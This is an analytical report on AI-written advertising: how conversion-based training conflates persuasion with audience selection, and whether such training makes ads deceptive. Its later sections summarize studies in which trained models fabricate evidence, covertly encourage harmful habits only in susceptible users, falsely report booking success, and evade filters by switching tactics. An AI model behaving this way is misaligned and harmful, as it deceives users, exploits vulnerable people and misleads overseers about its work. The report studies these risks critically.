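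Other things might limit how much a generator improves over repeated rounds of training. Training can make its ads more alike, which reduces the spread in their quality and leaves less to select from in the next round. Lessons about what persuades people can also go out of date, as they seem to have done between the 2018 and 2020 elections. A company could check whether its generator is still improving by regularly testing a random sample of its new ads against the same set of old ones, with similar audiences. The average of each new sample will keep rising if the generator is learning to persuade, and stay about the same if it is only producing more ads. The company can measure this average far more precisely than the quality of any single winner, because the errors in measuring individual ads largely cancel out.

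## Separating persuasion from audience selection

Comparing a generator's new ads with its old ones measures persuasion only if similar people see both. Ad platforms normally show each ad to different kinds of people, because predicting who will respond to which ad is a large part of what they sell. Conversions can therefore go up because the ads became more persuasive, because the platform matched them to people better, or because it found more people who were about to buy anyway.

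### With the ad and without it

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes, a framework that *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) traces to a 1974 paper by Donald Rubin. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if they see the ad and Y(0) if they don't. Each equals 1 if the person would buy the lamp in that case, and 0 if not. The effect of the ad on that person is Y(1) − Y(0).

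| | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect of the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana or Ben, who buys because of the ad | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe, who would buy anyway | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone who never buys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone the ad puts off | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining incrementality*, traces every complication in measuring what ads cause to this fact. But averages over groups are easier to work with. Among the people who see an ad,

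conversions per person = average Y(0) + average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

The first term is the baseline, the share of people who would have bought anyway. The second is the share who bought because of the ad, minus the share it put off buying. A loop that counts conversions rewards the sum, so the ad system can do well by finding more people like Chloe without persuading anybody.

### A loop that keeps the worse ad

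Suppose the lamp seller runs two variants, and the delivery system shows each to 100,000 people.

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Would buy anyway | 2,000 (2.0%) | 500 (0.5%) |
| Buy after seeing the ad | 2,200 (2.2%) | 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Incremental sales | 200 | 500 |
| Lift (incremental sales ÷ sales that would have happened anyway) | 10% | 100% |

A loop that counts conversions keeps A, which has more than twice as many as B. If the seller pays the platform $3 per conversion, the reports will show that both ads cost $3 per sale. But A costs $33 for each sale it caused, more than the lamp's $30 price, and B costs $6. The platform earns $6,600 from A and only $3,000 from B, so it has little immediate reason to correct the mistake.

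When most buyers would have bought anyway, persuasion has only a small effect on the reward. Suppose 1,000 people would buy without an ad, and the ad raises sales by 5%. The system then records 1,050 sales. An ad that was twice as persuasive would raise this to 1,100. Showing the original ad to an audience with 10% more people who would buy anyway would raise it to about 1,150, so a modest improvement in targeting would increase the reward more than doubling the ad's persuasive effect.

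Even a model that only writes ads can learn to select audiences, because delivery systems consider an ad's content when they choose who sees it. An ad that begins "Still thinking about that lamp?" may go mostly to people who have already looked at the lamp. If ads like that score well, the model will write more of them.

Platforms can get large gains from selection alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2025) describes a system at Pinterest that learns how much weight to give predicted clicks, long visits and purchases when it ranks ads for a particular person. In a live test, it raised the click-through rate by 9.7% on the traffic it handled, without changing the ads. That is more than the 6.7% AdLlama gained from training its ad-writing model on clicks, though the two tests were on different platforms. In July 2026,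 Meta reported increases of 8.3% in ad clicks and 15.7% in conversions on Facebook from models that rank ads and predict what users want but don't write ads.

### Divergent delivery

In the lamp example, B caused more sales than A, but B's message may not be more persuasive. Perhaps B reached people who had never heard of clip-on lamps, and A would have done even better with them. Braun and Schwartz analyze this problem, called divergent delivery, by distinguishing eligibility for an ad, which is random in a platform's test, from seeing the ad, which is not random.

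Braun and Schwartz saw this happen in 2018, when they helped the City of Detroit test job ads on Facebook and Instagram. They made twelve ads by combining three jobs, two headlines and two styles of text, and added two public service announcements for comparison. Over three weeks, 96,150 people aged 18 to 40 in and around Detroit saw at least one of the ads, and 50.2% were women. The table shows how the share of women varied between ads.

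| Ad | Share of viewers who were women |
|---|---|
| Domestic violence officer, picturing mostly women | 52.2% |
| Data analyst, picturing a woman | 49.7% |
| Patrol officer, picturing a man in front | 47.4% |
| Announcement about school attendance, set in a classroom | 57.0% |
| Announcement for a youth sports league, with male coaches | 50.8% |

The differences between the jobs are far larger than chance would produce, but only a few percentage points. A gender difference this small would rarely change which ad won. Braun and Schwartz are more worried about traits that the platform uses but doesn't report, such as which pages people visit. The gaps in those traits may be wider.

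They illustrate the danger with two ads, Words and Numbers, and two types of people, Poets and Quants. The figures below can be read as extra sales per 100 people.

| | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Average if 57% of viewers of both ads are Quants | Average in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 23 | 20 (42% Quants) |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 20 | 24 (74% Quants) |

Words is more persuasive with both types of people, but Numbers wins the test because more Quants see it, and Quants respond more to any ad. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Having a control group for each ad doesn't prevent it, because the measured effects of 20 and 24 are each correct for the people who saw that ad, but the two audiences contain different proportions of each type.

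The reversal requires a wide gap between the audiences. If 52% of the people who saw Words and 62% of those who saw Numbers were Quants, Words would still win, though its lead would shrink from about 3 to about 1. So it matters how much audiences typically differ, and Burtch and colleagues have the best data on this. They compared the two audiences in each A/B test on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarize a person when it ranks ads. In 46,912 of the tests, both variants had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding. Among these, when the goal was conversions, 32% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% expected by chance. When the goal was only awareness, 18% did, even though those tests averaged about five times as many impressions and could detect smaller differences.

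Most of the differences were not large. In the tests aimed at conversions, 14.4% of them exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, which is a gap of about 10 percentage points for a trait that half of people have. By comparison, the gap between 42% and 74% in Braun and Schwartz's example is nearly 0.7 standard deviations. Divergent delivery is common, and it is worst in the campaigns that matter most to a loop that learns from sales. But it probably distorts the size of an ad's advantage more often than it changes which ad wins.

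The tools' names make the problem easy to overlook. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) note in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that marketing researchers increasingly use these tools, which compare each ad together with the way the platform delivers it. Ali and colleagues described the same pattern in 2019 as skewed delivery.

### Attributed and incremental sales

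Platforms normally report attributed conversions, not incremental ones. They credit each attributed conversion to an ad according to a rule, commonly to the last ad that the buyer clicked in the previous seven days. This rule counts Chloe, who clicked on the way to a purchase she had already planned. It misses someone who saw the ad, didn't click, and typed in the shop's address the next day. Attribution can therefore overstate or understate the number of purchases an ad caused.

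*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compared last-click conversions with incremental conversions in 2,226 randomized experiments on Meta's platforms. Last-click conversions explained only 19% of the variation between campaigns in incremental conversions per dollar. They were better for simple decisions. An advertiser who used them to judge whether a campaign had paid off would have disagreed with the experiment in 12% to 20% of cases. But a generator learns from which ads did better and by how much, so a weak relationship with real effects is a bigger problem for it than for an advertiser deciding whether to renew a campaign.

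A platform could try to correct for audience selection by using everything it knows about its users. The same three researchers tested this approach in *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), using 663 large US experiments that advertisers had run on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. They ignored the control groups and compared people who had seen the ads with people who hadn't, adjusting for differences between the two groups using over 5,000 facts about each person. The table gives the median lift from the real experiments and from two methods of adjustment.

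| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method overstated the effect on purchases almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the methods, because Facebook chooses each ad in a fast auction and doesn't keep a full record of the information used in it. If researchers can't separate persuasion from selection using Facebook's own data after the ads have run, an ad system trained on ordinary sales records is unlikely to do so.

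The experiments also show that ads cause few of the purchases made by people who see them. With a lift of 5%, 100 of every 105 of those purchases would have happened anyway. The typical campaign in this sample was more like variant A than variant B. The sample covers only advertisers who chose to run large experiments, and it is more than six years old, so the typical lift today could be different.

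Search advertising has a similar problem, since someone who types a shop's name into a search engine is probably going there already. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2015 study of eBay's search ads by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis as evidence that companies can spend their advertising money very badly when they measure ads without experiments.

Experiments avoid these errors but have to be large. Gordon and colleagues cite several studies, including Lewis and Rao (2015), for the finding that ads usually have small effects, which only large, careful experiments can detect. The usual sample-size formula shows how large. Suppose 0.5% of people would buy a lamp without seeing an ad.

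| To detect reliably | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A lift of 100%, as with variant B | about 4,800 |
| A lift of 5%, compared with no ad | about 1.3 million |
| The difference between a lift of 5% and one of 6% | about 34 million |

The last row is the relevant one for training a generator, because an ad with a 6% lift is 20% more persuasive than one with a 5% lift. The median experiment in *Close Enough?* had about 7.3 million people in total. If it divided them equally, it could detect a 5% lift at this purchase rate, but it would be far too small to distinguish 5% from 6%. Even a very large platform could make only a limited number of comparisons that precise.

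### Optimizing for incremental conversions

Meta now offers a partial solution. Advertisers setting up a group of ads can choose between standard attribution and incremental attribution, which Meta says uses "models that predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad" (quoted in *Meta Shares More Info on its Incremental Attribution Tracking*). The choice affects the advertiser's reports and whom the delivery system tries to reach. Jon Loomer (2025), who makes a podcast about Meta ads, warns advertisers to expect fewer reported conversions with incremental attribution, because the models try to leave out people who would have bought anyway. His main example is remarketing, in which ads follow people who have already visited a shop.

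Meta can't observe whether an ad caused a particular sale, so the models have to learn this from experiments. Gordon and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, write that incremental attribution, which Meta developed separately, resembles their method, PIE.

1. Collect many past campaigns that ran as randomized experiments, so that their incremental conversions are known.
2. Describe each campaign by its settings, such as budget and industry, and by its ordinary results, such as CTR and last-click conversions.
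3. Train a model to predict incremental conversions per dollar from this description.
4. Apply the model to campaigns that had no control group.

PIE explained 88% of the variation between campaigns that weren't in its training data, compared with 19% for last-click conversions. But it needs a lot of experiments. It explained 37% when trained on 50 and 72% when trained on 400. The 88% figure also dropped to 72% for advertisers who weren't in the training data, and by about 21 percentage points for a year that wasn't.

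Meta's finance chief said in the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (January 2026) that the latest version of incremental attribution produced 24% more incremental conversions than standard attribution. A campaign that caused 150 lamp sales with standard attribution would cause 186 with the new version. Seven months after its launch, the feature had reached an annual run rate of several billion dollars. Meta's ad revenue that quarter was $58.1 billion, or about $232 billion a year, so a run rate below $10 billion would be less than 5% of the total. Most of Meta's advertising probably still used standard attribution.

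This counters the claim that platforms only learn to find ready buyers. A delivery system that avoids Chloe and looks for people whose minds an ad can change is closer to what people worried about persuasion have in mind. But the gain still comes from choosing people. Meta describes the feature as a way to direct delivery and report results, and has not said that it uses incremental conversions to train the models that write ads. The 24% could come entirely from showing the same ads to people who are easier to influence. That ability would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate people, but it is different from being able to write more persuasive messages.

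Training a generator on these predictions would also risk reward hacking, because PIE relies on correlations that hold in ordinary campaigns. For example, if campaigns with a high CTR usually cause more sales, a generator could raise its predicted incremental sales by making ads that attract clicks without increasing sales.

### Showing every variant to the same people

A platform can instead remove the audience difference by showing competing ads at random, as ByteDance did with AgenticGen's twelve videos for each product. If each video reaches similar people, the average Y(0) is the same for every video and cancels out when the company compares their total sales, so the comparison doesn't need a group without ads.

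An ordinary advertiser can come close to separating persuasion from audience selection on Meta, but only by turning off most of the features that make the platform valuable. Burtch and colleagues recommend giving every variant the same audience, budget, bids and schedule, choosing manually where the ads appear, and asking Meta to reach as many people as possible instead of the people most likely to buy. They also limited how often each person saw an ad. In one test set up this way, with five ads and 1.8 million impressions, they found no sign of divergent delivery. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest version of these criteria, and a search through two years of older data found 17 more.

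Braun and Schwartz argue that checking whether audiences match on age and gender isn't enough, because the audiences may still differ in ways nobody outside the platform can see. Burtch and colleagues largely address this problem in their own test by comparing audiences on the characteristics that Meta's ranking software uses. But outside advertisers can't repeat that check, and Burtch and colleagues say that no settings guarantee a balanced audience.

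Random delivery also doesn't help if the platform counts the wrong sales. Meta's lift tests count every purchase in both groups, but its A/B tests count only those attributed to an ad. Suppose two similar groups of 100,000 people each see a different lamp ad. One ad explains what the lamp does, and the other reads "Finish your order". Also suppose everyone who buys because of an ad clicks on it first.

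| | Explains the lamp | "Finish your order" |
|---|---|---|
| Would buy anyway | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would buy anyway and click on the ad first | 300 | 600 |
| Buy because of the ad | 100 | 50 |
| Attributed sales | 400 | 650 |
| All sales | 1,100 | 1,050 |

The second ad causes half as many sales but gets credit for many more, because people who were already going to buy use it to get to the shop quickly. A generator trained on attributed sales would learn to write ads that these people use this way, even though nobody selected the audience.

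This suggests another explanation for the 2.63% rise in conversion rate (CVR) that Bu and colleagues reported after training AgenticGen. The videos may have become more convincing, or they may have drawn more clicks from people who were already planning to buy. The training signal, CTR, doesn't distinguish between the two. A click from Chloe counts as much as one from Ana and is easier to get.

### What is left after these corrections

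If a platform delivered ads at random, counted all purchases and included enough people, the remaining gain would be a real effect of the ads, but much of it might not be persuasion in the sense people worry about.

Some ads work by informing people, as when Ana bought the lamp because she learned that it existed. Others work as reminders. Someone who has meant to buy a lamp for months but keeps forgetting may buy one after seeing the ad, and might never have bought one otherwise. That sale is incremental even though the ad didn't change the buyer's mind. An ad may also win a sale from a competitor. In Meta's lift tests, people in the control group see the next ad in the auction, which might be for another lamp. If a customer would have bought that one, the first company's sale counts as incremental, even though the customer would have bought a lamp either way.

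Ads can also make people buy something sooner than they otherwise would. For example, an ad for a short sale might lead 60 people to buy a lamp this month instead of next month.

| | Saw the ad | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in days 1 to 30 | 460 | 400 | +60 |
| Sales in days 31 to 90 | 740 | 800 | −60 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

A 30-day test would show a lift of 15%, and a 90-day test would show none. The median experiment in *Close Enough?* ran for 30 days. Short tests can also understate an ad's effect, because some people take longer than a month to act on it. The error is probably small for groceries and large for cars, furniture and other things people buy once and plan in advance.

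Lift can also hide persuasion because it subtracts the people an ad puts off from the people it wins over. An aggressive ad that gains 300 customers and loses 100 has the same lift as a gentle one that gains 200 and loses none. A company that measures only lift would not notice that the first ad strongly affected many more people.

A company could isolate the effect of wording by including a plain ad in the test, with the same picture, price and facts as the other ads but no attempt at style. The plain ad would inform and remind people about as well as any other. If similar groups of people saw each kind of ad, and the generator's ads caused many more sales over several months, the difference would be hard to explain except by how the generator presented the facts or by claims it added.

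### How to read a reported gain

Four checks are enough to tell what most reported gains mean.

1. Who was assigned at random. If a company randomly assigned people to see an ad or not, the difference in their purchases is due to the ad. If it assigned them to different variants and then let the delivery system choose who saw each one, the difference is due to the ads and the audiences together. If it assigned advertisers, the result also includes what the advertisers did with the tool. If it assigned nobody, the gain could have almost any cause.
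2. What it counted. All purchases are best. Attributed purchases include people who were going to buy anyway, and clicks and opens may have little to do with purchases. Predicted incremental conversions are only as good as the experiments behind the prediction.
3. What it compared the result with. A group without ads shows what the whole campaign caused. An older version of the same generator shows what training added. The average human-written ad is a fair comparison for the average AI-written ad, but not for the best of forty.
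4. How long it lasted. A test should run for longer than customers usually take to decide, and should keep counting after the campaign ends, to catch purchases that people only brought forward.

The table applies these checks to one set of experiments and four reported gains. Underneat is the Indian clothing brand that let Meta's software choose its audiences, placements and budgets.

| Result | Assigned at random | Counted | Compared with | Duration |
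|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues: median purchase lift of 5% | People | All purchases | No ad from the campaign | Median of 30 days |
| AdLlama: CTR +6.7% | Advertisers | Clicks | The same model without click training | Ten weeks |
| Meta's incremental attribution: +24% | Not stated | Incremental conversions | Standard attribution | Not stated |
| Meta's ranking and user models: +15.7% | Not stated | Conversions | Not stated | Not stated |
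| Underneat: +13% | Not stated | "Incremental" purchases | Setting up campaigns by hand | Not stated |

Meta gave the last three figures to investors on earnings calls, which don't usually include detailed methods. The figures may well come from sound experiments, but they measure improvements in ad delivery, and the ads themselves could have stayed the same.

To show that a generator had become more persuasive, a company would need to test its old and new ads on similar groups of people and track all their purchases for a few months. The published tests of AI-written ads fall well short of this.

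## Checking whether optimization makes ads deceptive or exploitative

An ad generator can increase sales by making false claims, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the lamp's battery lasts 4 hours, but the model wasn't given that fact and guesses 40 in one of every hundred ads. Those ads sell more lamps, and the buyers find out weeks later, after the platform has counted the sales. The reward doesn't depend on the battery's real life, so training reinforces "40 hours" like any other phrase that sells. If the phrase raises an ad's score by 0.3 and β is 0.1, as in the earlier reinforcement learning example, its odds go up about twentyfold, and roughly one ad in six will contain it.

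A reward based on sales can favor exploitation in the same way. A compulsive shopper's purchase counts as much as a purchase by someone who needs a lamp, so phrases that work mainly on compulsive shoppers will also become more common in the ads.

Optimization can make ads deceptive or exploitative only if the model writes a harmful version at least occasionally, that version sells better than the alternatives, and the reward doesn't account for the later harm. Experiments are needed to measure how much deception results, and most so far use simulated customers.

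### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou told the models to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o-mini played the 20 audience members, who included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and each had a short biography. Each member read two messages, wrote down some thoughts, and chose one of the messages.

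El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whichever message most of the audience chose. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each person thought of the messages. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new messages from each version for problems. The table gives the share with each problem and its relative change from before training.

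| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
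| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

Every rate rose except Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell. But some of the large percentage increases were very small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

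The abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama trained with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from one training run. Qwen's sales results don't show this trade-off, since its misrepresentation rose the most while its pitches did almost no better than before.

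The 6.3% gain in "sales" also measures something narrower than a shop's sales. Simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, and the 6.3% is the margin above an even split. They had to buy one of the two products, so the experiment can't show whether better pitches would lead people to buy more.

False claims can't explain most of that advantage. Text feedback raised the share of Llama's pitches with misrepresentation by 0.32 percentage points. Even if those extra pitches had won every contest, they would have added only 0.16 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, Llama mainly learned to write more appealing pitches.

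GPT-4o's judgments are reasonably good, matching human labels on 18 of 20 sales examples, but the definitions are loose. In the campaign statements and news posts, "disinformation" meant any number missing from the source, whether or not it was true. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou rightly call this a fabrication, but the case may well be silicone.

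El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation again rose in all four sales comparisons. With both audiences and both models pooled, the rate rose from about 1.7% of pitches to about 2.1%, a difference of roughly 1.4 standard errors. Populist language also rose in all four of its comparisons. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

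The results for the second audience also show how much the largest percentage increase depends on the untrained model's rate. With text feedback, Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media reached 4.79% for both audiences. That was a 189% increase from 1.66% in the first experiment and a 77% increase from 2.70% in the second. The untrained model had not learned from either audience, so its two rates should have differed only by chance.

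El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on real people. Across 49 pairs, each with one pitch from the text-feedback version and one from the original model, 38 participants chose the trained version's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, which puts the result 3.8 standard errors from an even split. But 19 people judged each pair, and they probably tended to agree. If their choices had a correlation of 0.2, the result would be only 1.8 standard errors from even. The test also measured only preference, and at a rate of 2.6%, just one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation.

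*Moloch's Bargain* is good evidence that a small amount of training on audience choices can improve a pitch, but weak evidence that such training makes sales pitches more deceptive.

### A prosecutor who invents evidence

Longer training against a skeptical audience had a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026; not the Baidu group) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to identify.

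With a juror who began at 10%, the 4-billion-parameter model raised the probability by 49 points before reinforcement learning and by 86 points after 100 steps of it. Over those steps, its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a seller persuading someone to view a house, a task they hadn't trained on.

The prosecutor used false information in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against a skeptical one. If the same pattern holds for ads, a generator is more likely to invent things about a mediocre lamp than about a good one, because accurate claims are enough to sell the good one. Several honest methods, including logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication.

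The training also made the models worse at recognizing their own fabrications. When the researchers showed them invented claims and asked whether the record supported them, later versions accepted more of them as supported, especially in the middle of the prosecutor's speech. Asking a trained generator whether its ads are accurate is therefore a poor check.

Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies:

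- Explaining the acceptable and unacceptable methods in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training.
- Training the models to spot fabricated evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it, but they misbehaved about as much as before.
- Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable method cut the number of such methods by more than half after 200 steps. It worked better on coercive language than on false claims.

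Training with the penalty made the models only about a quarter more persuasive, whereas training without it had raised persuasiveness by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger (with a slightly different prompt). The penalty reduced these gains less when training started from honest examples written by a stronger model, most clearly for the larger model.

All of this took place between AI models, and the same model acted as juror, identified the fabrications and set the penalties. Some of the improvement from penalties may therefore come from the prosecutor learning to write fabrications that this model doesn't catch. Human buyers also know more about lamps than a simulated juror knows about an eighteenth-century theft.

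### Finding the people it works on

A system that misleads only a few people can look honest on average. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about habits such as drug use. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. The model learned to distinguish the two groups using background details and encouraged harmful behavior only in the 2%, even when the background didn't explicitly describe those users as gullible.

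A reviewer reading 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely distinguished the trained model from the original. Adding ordinary safety training improved the trained model's test scores but barely changed its behavior in the therapy setting.

Filtering out bad conversations before training helped in some settings, but in another it replaced one bad behavior with one that is harder to catch. A flight-booking chatbot had learned to report success when its booking tool failed. With the filter, it stopped giving false confirmations and began discouraging users from taking the trip, with questions such as "Are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

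Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows that training can teach a model to find such people, but it doesn't measure how common they are. A model that writes one lamp ad for everybody can't target anyone, but the system that delivers the ads can. If the generator writes a variant that works on compulsive shoppers, the delivery system will learn from their purchases whom to show it to. A generator that writes a separate ad for each viewer could do both the writing and the targeting.

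### Clickbait and TikTok's quality score

Choosing text by clicks favors exaggeration, even when the text contains nothing false. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 105,000 headline versions from Upworthy's tests. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, this isn't explained by gloomier stories reaching readers who were more likely to click.

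An effect of 2.3% is small, and a negative headline can be true. But a model trained on many such differences may overuse the wording people prefer, as the generator in the later headline experiment did with "shocking".

As a countermeasure, ByteDance's AgenticGen uses a second reward model to check video ads for clickbait and visual defects. TikTok's advertising experts wrote standards for an ad's script, visuals, decoration and sound, covering five qualities such as logical coherence and consistency with the product. Three people compared each pair of videos, and Bu and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed. It picks the video people preferred 69.5% of the time, but the one with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, so quality and clicks are nearly unrelated here.

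The next table shows how often videos from each trained planner beat videos from the planner before this training.

| What training rewarded | Wins on predicted performance | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| 60% performance, 40% quality | 60.5% | 55.9% |

The mixed reward lowered performance by half a point and raised quality by about four points. That is a far better trade-off than the prosecutor's penalties produced, probably because good editing doesn't conflict with getting clicks the way honesty about weak evidence conflicts with winning a case. Rewarding performance alone also didn't reduce quality, which stayed slightly above even.

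But these win rates come from the same two reward models that guided the training, so they may overstate the gains. The standards also weren't written to detect lies. Of the five qualities they cover, the closest is consistency with the product, and another is how strongly the ad grabs attention. Keeping only unanimous judgments removes borderline cases, which are likely to include ads that mislead without saying anything false. Baidu's Interactor checks accuracy more directly by rewarding descriptions that agree with the advertiser's web page, but this works only if the page itself is accurate.

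### Scam ads on Meta's platforms

Deceptive ads are already common on large platforms, though the deception comes mostly from advertisers. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters that Meta had projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. According to internal documents, its platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion scam ads a day.

PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* reports that Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspects below that threshold higher prices. If Meta considered each advertiser in a group 90% likely to be fraudulent, and its estimates were accurate, about nine in ten would be frauds and all of them could keep advertising.

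Ars Technica's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025) reports that the documents also show Meta's systems targeted scam ads to the users most likely to click on them. A delivery system does this with any ad, but when the ad is a fraud, the same process finds the people most likely to fall for it, much as the therapy chatbot found its 2%.

Meta has since faced several lawsuits over scam ads. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026 and that Rhode Island became the first state to sue in October. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America was also fighting Meta in court in July. Meta calls Rhode Island's suit "unfounded" and says that in the past year it removed more than 159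 million scam ads, verified more advertisers and added warnings about suspicious requests. The 159 million can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, because one is a number of ads and the other is the number of times people saw them.

The newer complaints allege that Meta helped make the ads as well as deliver them. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta helped "create, refine, and distribute" fraudulent ads through design assistance and optimization tools (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). People who lost money to cryptocurrency scams make a similar claim about Meta's ad tools and AI in a proposed class action (Levine, 2026, *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit*). These are still allegations. A federal judge in California dismissed an earlier case about Meta's AI tools and investment scams because federal securities law barred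 the state claims, so the dismissal did not settle whether the tools helped the scammers (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*).

Even if the allegations are true, they describe a tool improving a criminal's existing lie. The worry about closed loops is that an honest lamp seller could upload accurate facts and get back an ad that falsely claims 40 hours. Demonstrating this would require the seller's original facts, the ads from before and after training, and evidence that the false claim spread because it increased sales, and no published case includes all three.

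The nearest documented case is that of REI, an outdoor retailer that Meta enrolled in an AI image tool by default. The case shows that a platform's software can change an honest company's ads without anyone at the company choosing the change. But nothing suggests that shoppers' responses drove the tool's changes, so the failure was in approval rather than optimization.

Scams could still influence an honest seller's ads through the training data. Scammers test their ads too, and those ads may get many clicks. A generator trained on a platform's past results would learn from them unless the company removed them first, and the company can only remove the scams it has recognized.

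### What works against deceit

Refunds make lying less profitable, but a training loop accounts for them only if the reward includes them. Suppose the honest ad sells 100 lamps at a profit of $10 each, with no returns. The ad that falsely promises 40 hours sells 120, and each return costs the seller the $10 profit plus another $8. The false ad still earns slightly more than the honest one with 11 returns, but less with 12, a return rate of 10%. Training a generator on sales alone would still reinforce the false ad, because it sells 20 more lamps.

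Many disappointed buyers won't return a $30 lamp because it isn't worth the trouble. Others never learn that anything was wrong. Ben bought his lamp because the ad said only three were left, and he can't check the warehouse. Subtracting refunds and complaints from the reward would discourage the generator from lying about the battery but not from inventing shortages. This would resemble the booking chatbot, which switched from the lie that the filter caught to another way of avoiding a bad rating.

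The prospect of repeat business discourages some sellers from misleading customers more than others. A company that hopes to sell the same person another desk lamp next year can lose that sale if the first lamp disappoints. Scammers and shops that plan to close in three months don't have that concern. The platform collects its fee from all of them, although it would eventually suffer if people stopped trusting its ads.

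Review before publication is the most direct protection because the seller knows whether claims about the product, such as how long its battery lasts, are true. This works only if the seller reads the ads and is willing to reject a deceptive one that would sell. AI companies can also refuse to train models for some purposes. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election campaign data as unsafe but accepted their sales and social media data.

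El and Zou note that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem. This is plausible for claims that people can check, but nobody has yet measured it in a live ad system. The simulations leave out nearly all of these forces, so they probably overstate the danger for established brands, but they may be about right for sellers who don't expect repeat customers.

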